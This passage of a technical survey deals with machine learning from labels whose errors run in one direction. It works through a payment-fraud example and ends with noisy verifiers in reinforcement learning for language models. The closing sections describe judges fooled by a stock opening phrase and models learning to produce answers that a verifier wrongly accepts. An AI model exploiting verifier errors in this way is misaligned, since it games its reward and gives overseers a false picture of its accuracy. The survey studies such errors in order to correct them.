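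In a separate test with misstated error rates, accuracy fell as the misstatement grew, but on average it mostly stayed close to the accuracy with the correct rates. The test's true rates were equal for the two classes. Misstating both by the same amount in the same direction changes neither β − α nor the cut, so the result is weak evidence about a company that underestimates β alone.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, extend both methods to unequal costs and to balanced accuracy.

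More recently, *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) applied the correction to a learner that sees feedback only on its own choices. Yuan trained small language models to choose among listed options, using only records of whether each chosen option was right. When Yuan flipped a known share of these records, the uncorrected model's confidence followed the corrupted success rate on average. Correcting the loss recovered most of the calibration that clean feedback gave. The flips were symmetric, so the experiment did not test one-directional errors, and it had only one run at each error rate.

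### Adding errors to make them symmetric

If the company can't change the learner, it can change the labels. Suppose it takes each payment recorded as legitimate and, with probability

f = (β − α) / (1 + β − α),

changes the record to fraud. For the fraud reviewer, f is 0.4/1.4 = 2/7. In 100 transactions, this turns 8 of the 28 missed frauds into correct records, and it adds about 8.6 false accusations among the 30 honest payments. Both error rates are then 2/7, and the recorded frequency rises from 42% to 58.6%. A learner that follows the majority now blocks, although the total number of wrong labels has risen slightly, from 28 to 28.6.

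Random changes destroy information, lowering J from 0.6 to 0.43. The learner then needs about 6.3 times as many labels as it would if they were all correct, or about twice as many as with the corrected label. But guarantees for symmetric errors now apply, including Toner and Storkey's result on choosing between models with faulty held-out labels.

The table compares the probability of deciding to block the 70% kind, the right decision, calculated from the binomial distribution.

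| Number of labels | Labels at face value | Cut moved to 0.3 | Random flips, then majority | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |

The dip between three and five labels with the moved cut is due to rounding. One fraud report out of three labels exceeds the 30% cut, but with five labels the learner needs two reports to exceed it. A single extra label can therefore still do harm on average, but the decline no longer persists as more labels are added.

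### Asking more than one reviewer

Another way to change the labels is to have several people review the same payment. In *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, Heinecke and Reyzin (2019) apply this approach to workers with different, unknown error rates, each below one half. Their algorithm has many workers label a small set of examples and takes the majority answer as the truth. It then uses those answers to find the most accurate workers and gives them most of the labelling. The guarantee assumes that workers err independently and that every example is equally hard for a given worker. In their model, a worker asked twice about the same example gives the same answer, so only a different worker adds information.

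A majority vote among reviewers is a poor choice when errors run in one direction. If reviewers independently miss 40% of frauds, a majority vote of three still misses 35%, which exceeds the 29% limit for the 70% kind. A majority vote needs nine reviewers to get below that limit. But because reviewers never accuse an honest payer, the company can treat a single report as proof. Two reviewers then miss only 16% of frauds, and the recorded frequency for the 70% kind is 58.8%. These figures assume that reviewers miss frauds independently, but frauds that are hard for one reviewer to spot are probably hard for another as well.

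### Ranking and balanced error

Uniform errors with a positive J preserve the order of cases, so a learner can produce a good ranking without knowing α or β. The usual measure of a ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives a formula that relates errors in ranking to the share of true positives in each recorded class. Let this share be θ among recorded positives and θ′ among recorded negatives. Rearranged, the formula is

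recorded AUC − 1/2 = (θ − θ′) × (true AUC − 1/2).

In the stream split equally between the 70% and 10% kinds, every recorded fraud is genuine and 21% of the payments recorded as legitimate are frauds. The best ranking has a true AUC of 0.81 and a recorded AUC of 0.75. The errors make every informative ranking look worse than it is, but they don't change which one is best. A company that can block only a fixed number of payments a day needs only this ranking.

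Balanced error, a related measure, averages the error rates on the two classes. To minimise it, the learner blocks the kinds of payment whose fraud rate η exceeds π, the fraud rate of the whole stream. In the records, these rates become α + Jη and α + Jπ, so α and J cancel out when the learner compares them. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues with first showing that, for both AUC and balanced error, the best rule on corrupted labels is also the best rule on clean ones.

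In the equally split stream, π is 40% and the recorded average is 24%. The learner blocks the 70% kind, which has a recorded rate of 42%, and allows the 10% kind, which has a recorded rate of 6%. These choices also minimise ordinary error. But a cut at π isn't always close to one half. If the stream has four equally common kinds that are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% fraudulent, π is 75%, and the rule with the lowest balanced error allows the first two kinds even though most of those payments are frauds. If the stream contains only the 70% kind, blocking and allowing have the same balanced error, so the learner can't use it to choose between them. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that, to minimise ordinary error, the learner needs θ, θ′ and the share of positives among the cases it will have to decide.

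Errors whose rate depends on the case can also ruin the ranking. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the ranking stays correct under a broad range of such errors, but others can reverse it. Suppose one kind of payment is 50% fraudulent and the reviewer misses 10% of the frauds, while another is 90% fraudulent and the reviewer misses 70%. The recorded fraud rates are 45% and 27%, so the riskier kind looks safer.

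### Peer loss and peer prediction

Peer loss, which Yang Liu and Hongyi Guo introduced in 2020, also avoids the need to estimate the error rates. The learner adds up its ordinary loss on each case, then subtracts the loss it would have if the labels were shuffled among the cases. This removes the advantage of a rule that always predicts the most commonly recorded class.

A short calculation shows why this works when the loss just counts wrong decisions. The difference between the two losses is −2 times the covariance of the learner's decision with the recorded label. Under uniform errors, that covariance is J times the decision's covariance with the true label, so the same rule is best for both. But the covariance with the true label equals π(1 − π) times the difference between the share of frauds the rule blocks and the share of honest payments it blocks. Minimising the peer loss is therefore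 equivalent to minimising the balanced error, and has the same limits. When all payments look alike, blocking everything and allowing everything both have a peer loss of zero.

Liu and Helmbold (2019), in *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, consider a learner that has no labels and must choose which of several experts to follow. It scores each expert against a reference answer derived from all the experts' predictions. Scoring by simple agreement would favour the experts who follow the crowd, so Liu and Helmbold correct the score for the reference answer's error rate, which the learner must know or estimate. The learner's average regret against the true outcomes then shrinks towards zero with high probability. The basic version assumes that the error rate is known, symmetric and below one half, and that one expert is better than the rest by some margin. Liu and Helmbold extend it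 to known asymmetric rates and to estimated ones.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Because α is zero, methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples also apply to the fraud reviewer's records. In 2008 Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed that if every positive case has the same chance of being labelled, the probability that a case is labelled is that chance multiplied by the probability that the case is positive. The fraud reviewer catches each fraud with probability 0.6, so a case with a 0.42 probability of being labelled has a 0.42/0.6 = 0.70 probability of being fraud, as before. This is the corrected label with α set to zero, so the learner has to know or estimate only β. The method assumes that α is zero and that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every fraud.

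Newer methods drop the second assumption and estimate a separate labelling probability for each case. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) tests how much worse such a method performs when these estimates are wrong. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.15 to the estimates tended to worsen the ranking, though only slightly on several data sets. These errors averaged zero, whereas a company that underestimates how much its reviewer misses would err in the same direction every time.

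In the fraud example, a learner trained only on the reports that the company trusts would block the 10% kind too, because those reports are all frauds. Yuan tested a similar approach on customers' questions to a bank, with feedback that was always correct. A model trained only on the answers that turned out right was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than one that also learned from wrong answers. It was also too confident. When it gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, it was right 94.2% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the other model, which gave such high probabilities less often.

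### Losses for symmetric errors and for clear cases

A loss is symmetric if its values for all possible labels add up to the same constant for every prediction. Mean absolute error is a common example. With two classes, symmetric label errors rescale the expected value of such a loss and add a constant to it, as they do to a rule's disagreement rate, so the best prediction stays the same.

This doesn't protect against the fraud reviewer. Counting wrong decisions is itself a symmetric loss, and it is what the original learner minimised when it followed the majority and allowed the 70% kind. Mean absolute error leads to the same decision. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that symmetric losses also tolerate asymmetric errors, but only if some rule has zero loss on the true labels. No rule does when 30% of identical-looking payments are honest. (Symmetric losses do have a use with one-directional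 errors, since the AUC formula above holds for any of them.)

Zhou and colleagues propose asymmetric losses, which despite their name are not designed specifically for asymmetric errors. Training with such a loss puts all the probability for a case on its most frequent label. This removes the influence of wrong labels as long as the true label is the most frequent for every case. For the 70% kind, "legitimate" is the most frequent label, at 58%, so the learner becomes certain of the wrong answer.

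Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, compared several of these losses on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives final accuracy on test images, averaged over three runs.

| Loss | 40% symmetric errors | 20% asymmetric errors | 40% asymmetric errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (symmetric) | 82.0% | 77.2% | 57.9% |
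| Normalised cross-entropy (symmetric) | 69.4% | 72.2% | 65.3% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, asymmetric version | 83.4% | 86.7% | 60.9% |
| The asymmetric loss plus mean absolute error | 85.3% | 78.3% | 57.8% |
| Normalised plus reverse cross-entropy (both symmetric) | 85.9% | 88.6% | 77.9% |

At an error rate of 40%, every loss did worse with asymmetric errors, by between 4 and 27 percentage points. The true label was still the most frequent, so the theory predicts that the best possible network under these losses would have been right, but training did not reach that network. Wang and colleagues note that mean absolute error is hard to optimise and recommend pairing losses that have different strengths.

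Their own proposal modifies the squared error with a parameter a, where a = 1 gives the ordinary version. When the true label has only one alternative, their condition requires a to be at least 5 if the true label has 60% of the records, and at least 50 if it has 51%. If the wrong label has 58%, as in the fraud example, any a above 6.25 makes the learner certain of that wrong label.

Networks can also memorise wrong labels even when trained with a robust loss. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) tested two such losses on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off or fell in several noise settings.

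### Medians and limits on corruption

Medians and trimmed averages, which statisticians often use to guard against extreme values, don't help either, because the reviewer's mistaken zeros look the same as correct ones. The median label for the 70% kind is "legitimate". Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of labels before averaging gives 40%, which is further from the truth than the plain average of 42%. The median of means divides the labels into groups and takes the median of the group averages, but with large groups those averages are all close to 42%.

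Corruption-robust bandit algorithms are designed for an adversary that can falsify feedback at most C times. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives one comparison per round between its own behaviour and a fixed reference. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in directions where its estimates are uncertain, since a false label would do the most damage there. It sets the weight before receiving the label and requires a known upper limit on C.

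When the goal is the best average result, the bound on regret over K rounds has one term that grows like √K and one that grows in proportion to C. Up to about √K false labels therefore leave the order of the bound unchanged. Over 10,000 rounds that is about 100 labels, but a reviewer who mislabels 28% of the 70% kind would supply 2,800. When a fixed share of labels is wrong, C and the bound both grow in proportion to K, so the bound no longer implies that the learner improves.

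The corrected label carries over to bandits if the company knows the error rates for each action, as in Gajane and colleagues' algorithms. But sometimes a bandit shouldn't correct for missed successes. Kaluguri and Karamchandani (2026), in *Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations*, consider a learner that tries a short list of options in order and takes the first one that passes an imperfect check, as a company might do with answers from several language models. If the check never passes a bad option, ranking the options by how often they pass is optimal, even if the check misses good results more often for some options than for others. A good result that doesn't pass earns nothing, so the learner should use the recorded success rates without correcting them.

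The same would be true of the phone warning if a bank paid the company only for recorded cancellations. The phone warning would then be worth 0.42 per customer, less than the app warning's 0.50. In the original example, a cancellation prevents a fraud whether or not anyone records it, so the learner has to correct for the missing ones. When the check also passes bad options, at rates that differ between options, Kaluguri and Karamchandani show that scoring each option separately cannot, in general, identify the best list. Their algorithm for this case also uses the true outcome of each option it takes, so it has clean labels for exactly the results that passed.

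### Comparison of the methods

The table applies each method to the 70% kind with the fraud reviewer's labels, assuming there are many of them.

| Method | What it requires | What it guarantees | Decision on the 70% kind | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved cut or class weights | β − α, or both rates if costs differ | The right decision for each kind of case | Block | Error rates that vary by case; for weights, also rules that are too simple |
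| Corrected label or loss | α and β | Correct estimates on average, at about 3.2 times the number of labels here | Block | Wrong rates, or J near zero |
| Random flips | β − α | Symmetric errors, at about 6.3 times the number of labels here | Block | Wrong rates, or unequal costs without a further correction |
| Two reviewers, one report enough | No false alarms and independent misses | A miss rate of β² | Block | Frauds that both reviewers tend to miss |
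| Ranking by AUC | Uniform errors and J above zero | The best order of cases | None | Decisions that need a cut |
| Balanced error or peer loss | Uniform errors and J above zero | The lowest balanced error | None, if this is the only kind | Streams where the overall fraud rate is far from one half |
| Positive and unlabelled learning | α = 0 and a known or estimated β | Correct estimates on average | Block | False alarms, or misses that vary by case |
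| Symmetric losses | Symmetric errors, or a rule with no true loss | The same best rule as with clean labels | Allow | One-directional errors in cases that look alike |
| Asymmetric losses | The true label is the most frequent for every case | The same best rule as with clean labels | Allow | Cases that look alike but have different true labels |
| Medians and trimmed averages | Few extreme values | Limited influence of each extreme value | Allow | Errors that look like ordinary labels |
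| Corruption-robust bandits | A limit on the total number of false labels | Regret that grows in proportion to that number | No useful guarantee | A fixed share of false labels |

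## Can a learner discover from its own feedback that the labels are biased?

Recorded labels alone can't reveal the bias. In the fraud example, the reviewer reports fraud in 42% of payments. The learner would see the same thing if only 42% of payments were fraudulent and the reviewer missed none. Each label has a 42% chance of being "fraud" under both explanations, so any given sequence of labels is as likely under one as under the other. A learner that gives them even odds at the start will still give them even odds after a million labels. Yet the right decision is to block if the reviewer is missing fraud and to allow if only 42% of payments are fraudulent.

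Many other explanations fit too. If the reviewer never accuses an honest payer, β can be anything from 0 to 0.58, and the true fraud rate is 0.42/(1 − β), which ranges from 42% to 100%. Blocking is right only if β is above 0.16. If the reviewer sometimes accuses honest payers, even a true fraud rate of 30% fits, with α at 17% and β at zero. Statisticians call quantities like these non-identifiable, because the data cannot determine them. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for problems with several classes, where the data do not determine the error rates without further assumptions about structure.

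Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, built pairs of problems like this. In each of the 19 runs they analysed, a program searched a simulated landscape for the best outcomes and came to rank region A above region B, although B was better. They had screened the runs for this error. For each run, they then built a matching landscape in which A was better but the observations at the same places were identical, so only a comparison with the known truth could distinguish the two.

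### Cases that are certain

An added assumption can let the learner recover the error rates. The most common assumption is that the data include anchor points, which *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) defines as cases that belong to a class with probability one, or close to it. The recorded frequency, α + Jη, equals 1 − β when η is 1 and α when η is 0. If the company knows that a certain kind of payment is always fraudulent, and the reviewer reports fraud in 60% of such payments, β must be 0.4.

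The company doesn't have to know which kind of payment is certain to be fraudulent, as long as one exists. Suppose 1,000 payments are divided equally among four kinds that are 100%, 70%, 10% and 0% fraudulent. The company knows none of these rates, but it knows that the reviewer makes no false accusations and misses the same share of frauds in each kind.

| Kind of payment | Recorded as fraud | Recorded as legitimate | Missed frauds, largest estimate | Estimated fraud rate |
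|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| B | 105 | 145 | 70 | 70% |
| C | 15 | 235 | 10 | 10% |
| D | 0 | 250 | 0 | 0% |

The missed frauds must have the same mix of kinds as the reported ones, so their numbers are 150k, 105k, 15k and 0 for some k. But kind A has only 100 payments recorded as legitimate, so k can't exceed 100/150, or 2/3. If k is 2/3, the reviewer missed 180 of 450 frauds, so β would be 0.4.

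Smaller values of k fit the records equally well, and k = 0 would mean that the reviewer missed nothing. Choosing the largest value is right only if some kind of payment is all fraud. Blanchard, Scott and colleagues give the general condition for two unknown error rates, called mutual irreducibility, which is that neither the true distribution of frauds nor that of honest payments is a mixture containing some of the other. They prove that this is equivalent to η reaching both 0 and 1, or coming arbitrarily close to them. Under this condition, exactly one solution with J above zero fits the records, and it is the one with the most label error. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes a method that similarly looks for the solution with the cleanest classes, but it gives no guarantee without anchor points.

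Real cases rarely fall neatly into four kinds. Blanchard and colleagues therefore train a classifier on some of the faulty records and use it to score the rest. For each possible cutoff, they compare the shares of the two recorded classes that fall below it. They use the lowest ratio, with a margin for chance, in place of k. They then swap the classes and repeat the procedure to get the other error rate.

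In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, 10% of the labels in one recorded class and 25% in the other were wrong, and the method estimated 13% and 26%. A simpler method, which uses the highest and lowest predicted probabilities, gave 11% and 6%, though other researchers have reported better results with it. No method of this kind can approach the true error rates at a guaranteed speed for every distribution.

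### How wrong the estimate can be

A rough guess at β can be enough, as it was for the 70% and 10% kinds. A kind of payment that is 40% fraudulent leaves less room for error. The reviewer reports fraud in 24% of these payments, so the learner correctly allows them only if it assumes a miss rate below 0.52. The 70% kind requires an assumed rate above 0.16, so any rate between 0.16 and 0.52 gives the right decision for both.

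The company could get such an estimate from a small test of the reviewer. If it sent the reviewer 20 known frauds of these kinds without revealing that they were frauds, the share missed would fall inside the range 86% of the time. With 50 known frauds, that would rise to 94%.

Anchor points can still give an estimate outside the range. Suppose the stream contains only the 70% and 40% kinds, neither of which is always fraudulent. If a company assumes that one of them is, it will take the highest recorded rate, 42%, as 1 − β and set β at 0.58. It will then conclude that the two kinds are 100% and 57% fraudulent, and wrongly block the 40% kind.

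If error rates vary from case to case, the estimate can also be too low. The payments that are certain to be fraudulent may be the crudest, and a reviewer might miss only 10% of those while missing 40% of the frauds among the kind of payment that is fraudulent 70% of the time. The company would then set β at 0.1 and the cutoff at 0.45, and it would keep allowing the 70% kind. It could not detect the mistake from its records, because case-dependent error rates cannot be identified without further assumptions, as *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* points out. According to *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021), most existing methods assume that the rates do not vary from case to case.

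Anchor points can also be hard to find. *Beyond Images* (2022) notes that when features are low quality, few cases are certain to belong to one class. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) instead assumes that a case and its nearest neighbours have the same true label, so the neighbours' recorded labels work like repeated labels for one case. But the fraud example violates this assumption too, because an honest payment and a fraudulent one can look identical.

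### Several reviewers for the same payment

The company can learn things from having more than one person review the same payment that it can't learn from reviewing more payments. If two reviewers never missed a fraud and never accused an honest payer, they would agree on every payment. Suppose instead that each independently misses 40% of frauds, but still never accuses an honest payer. Each will then confirm 60% of the frauds the other reports, so the company can estimate 1 − β, the share of frauds a reviewer catches, from the overlap.

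This shortcut requires α to be zero. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show how to estimate both error rates for each of two reviewers. The company splits the payments into two groups with different true fraud rates, such as those with high and low risk scores. In each group it measures how often each reviewer reports fraud and how often both do. This gives six equations for six unknowns, which are the two error rates for each reviewer and the fraud rate for each group. They prove that the solution is unique if J is above zero for both reviewers. With three or more informative reviewers, the groups are unnecessary. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that two independent labels per case are not enough when the error rates vary from case to case, but three are.

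Independence is a strong requirement. Suppose both reviewers miss 10% of crude frauds and 70% of equally common elaborate ones, as in the earlier example. Most of the frauds each reviewer reports are then crude, so the other reviewer confirms 75% of them. The company would estimate β at 0.25. It would also estimate a fraud rate of 56% for the kind whose true rate is 70%, which is too low but still high enough for the company to block that kind. If both reviewers missed exactly the same frauds, they would always agree, and the company would estimate β at zero.

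### Warning signs that fail to appear

The usual checks on a learner compare its output with the recorded labels, so its scores can improve while its decisions get worse. As the fraud learner's labels increase from one to 101, its true accuracy falls from 47% to 32%, but its expected agreement with new labels from the reviewer rises from 51% to 57%. Its estimated fraud rate settles near 42%, which matches the reports almost exactly. Hanada and Futami found that adjusting a model's probabilities to fit faulty labels can make them fit the truth less well.

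Zhang and colleagues observed a similar divergence when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems. They gave it wrong answers to some of the problems and correct answers to the rest. Training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its training data, fell and levelled off, while accuracy on the problems with wrong answers declined. The same happened when they repeatedly updated the training answers with ones the model had generated.

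In another experiment, an image classifier was trained first on correct labels, then on labels that were corrupted for one class. Whenever the model classified an image of that class correctly, the image's label had a 50% chance of changing to the most likely wrong class. Loss rose briefly when the corruption began, then fell, while accuracy on clean images of that class declined overall. Corrupted stages of different lengths ended with accuracy between 23% and 50%, though longer stages did not always end with lower accuracy. The brief rise in loss could have served as a warning, but only because the earlier labels were correct. The fraud reviewer makes the same errors from the start, so the company would see no such rise.

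Held-out data can fail as a check even when every label is correct. Zhang and colleagues selected chest X-rays so that all the patients with enlarged hearts had been imaged from one direction and all the healthy patients from the other. The model scored 97.9% on held-out images selected the same way, but only about 40% when the researchers broke the link between disease and direction.

### What a few clean labels are worth

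Clean labels supply what the reviewer's records lack, and a few can be worth more than any number of biased ones. If the learner estimates the fraud rate by the share of labels that report fraud, its expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. With m clean labels this is 0.21/m. With n labels from the reviewer it is

0.28² + 0.2436/n,

where 0.28 is the bias of the recorded rate.

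| Number of labels | Expected squared error, clean labels | Expected squared error, reviewer's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.078 |

Three clean labels therefore give a better estimate of the rate than unlimited labels from the reviewer. The number needed rises sharply as the bias shrinks. If the reviewer missed only 10% of frauds, the company would need 43 clean labels. Three clean labels are still too few for a reliable decision, since a majority vote over them chooses wrongly 22% of the time.

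The company can do better by combining the two sources, because audits that measure the bias in the reviewer's labels make those labels useful. The reviewer never invents frauds, so the only uncertain payments are those recorded as legitimate, 48% of which are frauds. Suppose the company has enough of the reviewer's labels to know that the recorded fraud rate is 42%, and it audits ten payments drawn at random from those recorded as legitimate. Blocking is right if more than 14% of that group are frauds, so the company blocks if the audit finds at least two. This rule is right about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote over ten clean labels for randomly chosen payments.

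### Random audits when sources disagree

Audits can also show a learner which sources of feedback to trust. Suppose two evaluators prefer the phone warning from the earlier bandit example and eight prefer the app warning. The ratings are the same whether the two are honest and the eight biased, or the reverse, so no way of averaging them can determine which warning is better.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, state a theorem of this kind for an honest minority and conclude that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds if there are no audits. The example in their proof has a gap. The honest evaluators' scores change between its two problems while the biased evaluators' scores stay fixed, so the ratings would differ. Swapping the honest and biased evaluators' roles, as in the example of the two warnings, does make the ratings identical,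 but the honest evaluators are then a majority in one of the two cases.

The simulation has ten evaluators and five actions. Two evaluators are honest, and five give every action a high score. The other three are truthful in half of the situations and reverse the scores in the rest. In some rounds, picked at random, an audit reveals whether the chosen action was good. The learner compares the audit result with each evaluator's score and updates its estimate of how far to trust that evaluator in similar situations. It then weights all scores by that trust, including those from rounds with no audit.

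With audits, the learner's regret levelled off near 100. Regret kept growing in proportion to time for both a standard bandit algorithm and one that used the median rating, and the median algorithm did worse. The learner failed to identify which raters to trust when audits covered less than about 1% of rounds. Its performance improved steeply as audits increased to about 5% of rounds, and further audits added little.

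Those percentages come from an artificial setting with a fixed mix of evaluators. Ghasemi and Crowley's theory also suggests that the number of audits in the disputed situations matters more than their share, so a longer stream might need a smaller share. They assume that audits identify reliable evaluators more often than chance and that nobody tampers with the audits. Auditors who share the reviewer's weakness would be less useful. In the fraud example, an auditor who checked random payments and missed 20% of frauds would find a fraud rate of 56%, still high enough to justify blocking. An auditor who missed 30% would find a rate of 49%, and the company would allow the payments.

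### Finding wrong labels without clean data

Some methods try to find individual wrong labels by looking for labels that conflict with the features of their cases. A high loss is a common sign of such a conflict, but a network trained for long enough memorises its wrong labels, so their loss becomes small.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the gradient, which describes how training on an example would change each of the network's weights. Memorising a wrong label shrinks the gradient but largely preserves its pattern across the weights. The method compares each example's pattern with the average pattern for every class. It then gives the example the label of the closest other class and flags the original label if the pattern fits better after the change.

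They tested this on photographs with asymmetric errors, changing 40% of the labels in each affected class to a similar class, such as truck to car. The table compares it with the loss and with confident learning, an established method that trains additional models and checks each label against predictions from a model that was not trained on it. AUC here is the probability that a wrong label is rated more suspicious than a right one.

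| Measure | CIFAR-10, 20.1% of labels wrong | CIFAR-100, 39.9% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, gradient pattern | 0.992 | 0.935 |
| AUC, confident learning | 0.919 | 0.691 |
| AUC, loss | 0.809 | 0.590 |
| Labels flagged, gradient pattern | 17.9% | 26.7% |
| Labels flagged, confident learning | 17.4% | 47.4% |
| Flags that were correct, gradient pattern | 96% | 95% |
| Flags that were correct, confident learning | 77% | 56% |

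The gradient method was much better at finding the wrong labels, but on CIFAR-100 it flagged too few of them, so its count would understate the error rate. It was also weaker on text. In nine tests with human or symmetric errors, its average AUC was 0.72.

Few other results address one-directional errors. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) looks for examples whose features inside a network are far from those of the rest of their class, and reports finding more wrong labels than confident learning. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) tests its method only on symmetric errors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) found that no method was best in every setting. The most consistent one averaged a network's predicted probabilities over training and compared the recorded label with the most probable other label.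 But the benchmark has each method flag a share of labels equal to the true error rate, which the fraud company doesn't know.

None of these methods could pick out the missed frauds in the fraud example. The 28 missed frauds and the 30 honest payments look the same and have the same recorded label, so any method must give them the same score. The 42 fraud reports stand out because they disagree with the learner's prediction of "legitimate". A method that removed labels that disagree with the prediction would remove only correct ones, and no recorded fraud would remain.

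*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a similar danger in astronomy, where wrong labels are much more common among "bogus" detections than among real events. Discarding the examples with the highest loss can remove rare real events whose labels are correct. The paper addresses this by setting a separate discard rate for each recorded class. In the fraud example, the company could keep every fraud report and discard 48% of the payments recorded as legitimate. Even if it chose these at random, 42 fraud reports and 30 legitimate records would remain, and the learner would block. But the company would again need an estimate of how many frauds the reviewer misses to choose a suitable rate.

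## What happens when a verifier with one-directional errors trains a language model?

If a verifier's errors are uniform and J is above zero, they should mostly slow training. But if the errors depend on what the model writes, the model can learn to produce answers the verifier wrongly accepts, and the model's true accuracy can stall or collapse.

### How a verifier's marks change the model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts problems with checkable answers, and a verifier's marks serve as the reward. The most popular method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

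1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier marks each answer 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected).
3. The program subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the standard deviation of the group's marks. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

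If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. A correct answer that the verifier rejects also gets −0.58, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it.

A correct answer is the positive case here, so β is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, and α is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give an example of each error. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. A language model acting as judge may accept a wrong answer because it opens with "Let's solve this problem step by step". In tests they cite, judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers with that opening. They also cite an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based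 checker rejected were correct. (That is a share of the rejections, so it is not β.)

### Why uniform errors should only slow training

GRPO only compares answers to the same question, so uniform errors preserve their order, as they did for the bandit with two warnings. Rad and colleagues turn this argument into an equation. Write p for the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. With large groups and small steps, p falls at the rate

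c × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where c depends on the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. The average marks of correct and wrong answers differ by J, and GRPO divides by σ, which gives the factor J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. An update needs both correct and wrong answers to compare, and a given change in the model's internal scores moves a probability less when it is close to 0 or 1.

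Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. When J is positive, p falls towards zero; when J is negative, p rises towards one; and when J is zero, p has no tendency to move. In this model, errors that leave J positive change how fast the language model learns but not where it ends up.

The table applies the equation to three verifiers that all have a J of 0.6. It shows the speed of learning with each verifier as a share of the speed with correct marks.

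| Model's current accuracy | Rejects 40% of correct answers | Gets 20% of each kind wrong | Accepts 40% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 41% | 36% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% | 65% |
| 90% | 36% | 41% | 76% |
| 99% | 12% | 15% | 77% |

A verifier that rejects some correct answers does little harm while the model is weak, but it slows the last stage of training, because most rejections are mistakes once the model is nearly always right. Rad and colleagues show that, in the long run, the share of wrong answers after t steps shrinks like 1/t if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers (β > 0), and like 1/t² if it never does (β = 0).

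The result assumes that training doesn't penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Many versions of GRPO include such a penalty, known as a KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that errors then lower the final accuracy as well as the speed. If a₀ is the original accuracy and λ the strength of the penalty, training settles at an accuracy a for which

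a/(1 − a) = a₀/(1 − a₀) × exp(J/(λσ)).

With λ = 1, a model that starts at 30% accuracy approaches 100% with correct marks, but only 60% with the verifier that rejects 40% of correct answers. A weaker penalty makes this gap much smaller. With the same verifier, the model reaches 83% at λ = 0.5 and above 99% at λ = 0.1. Rad and colleagues' equation also gives an end point that depends on J once they add the penalty, so the two analyses agree.

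### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, without a KL penalty to write Python programs. They treated unit test results as the correct marks and flipped some at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps.

| α | β | J | Problems solved at the first attempt | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
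| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

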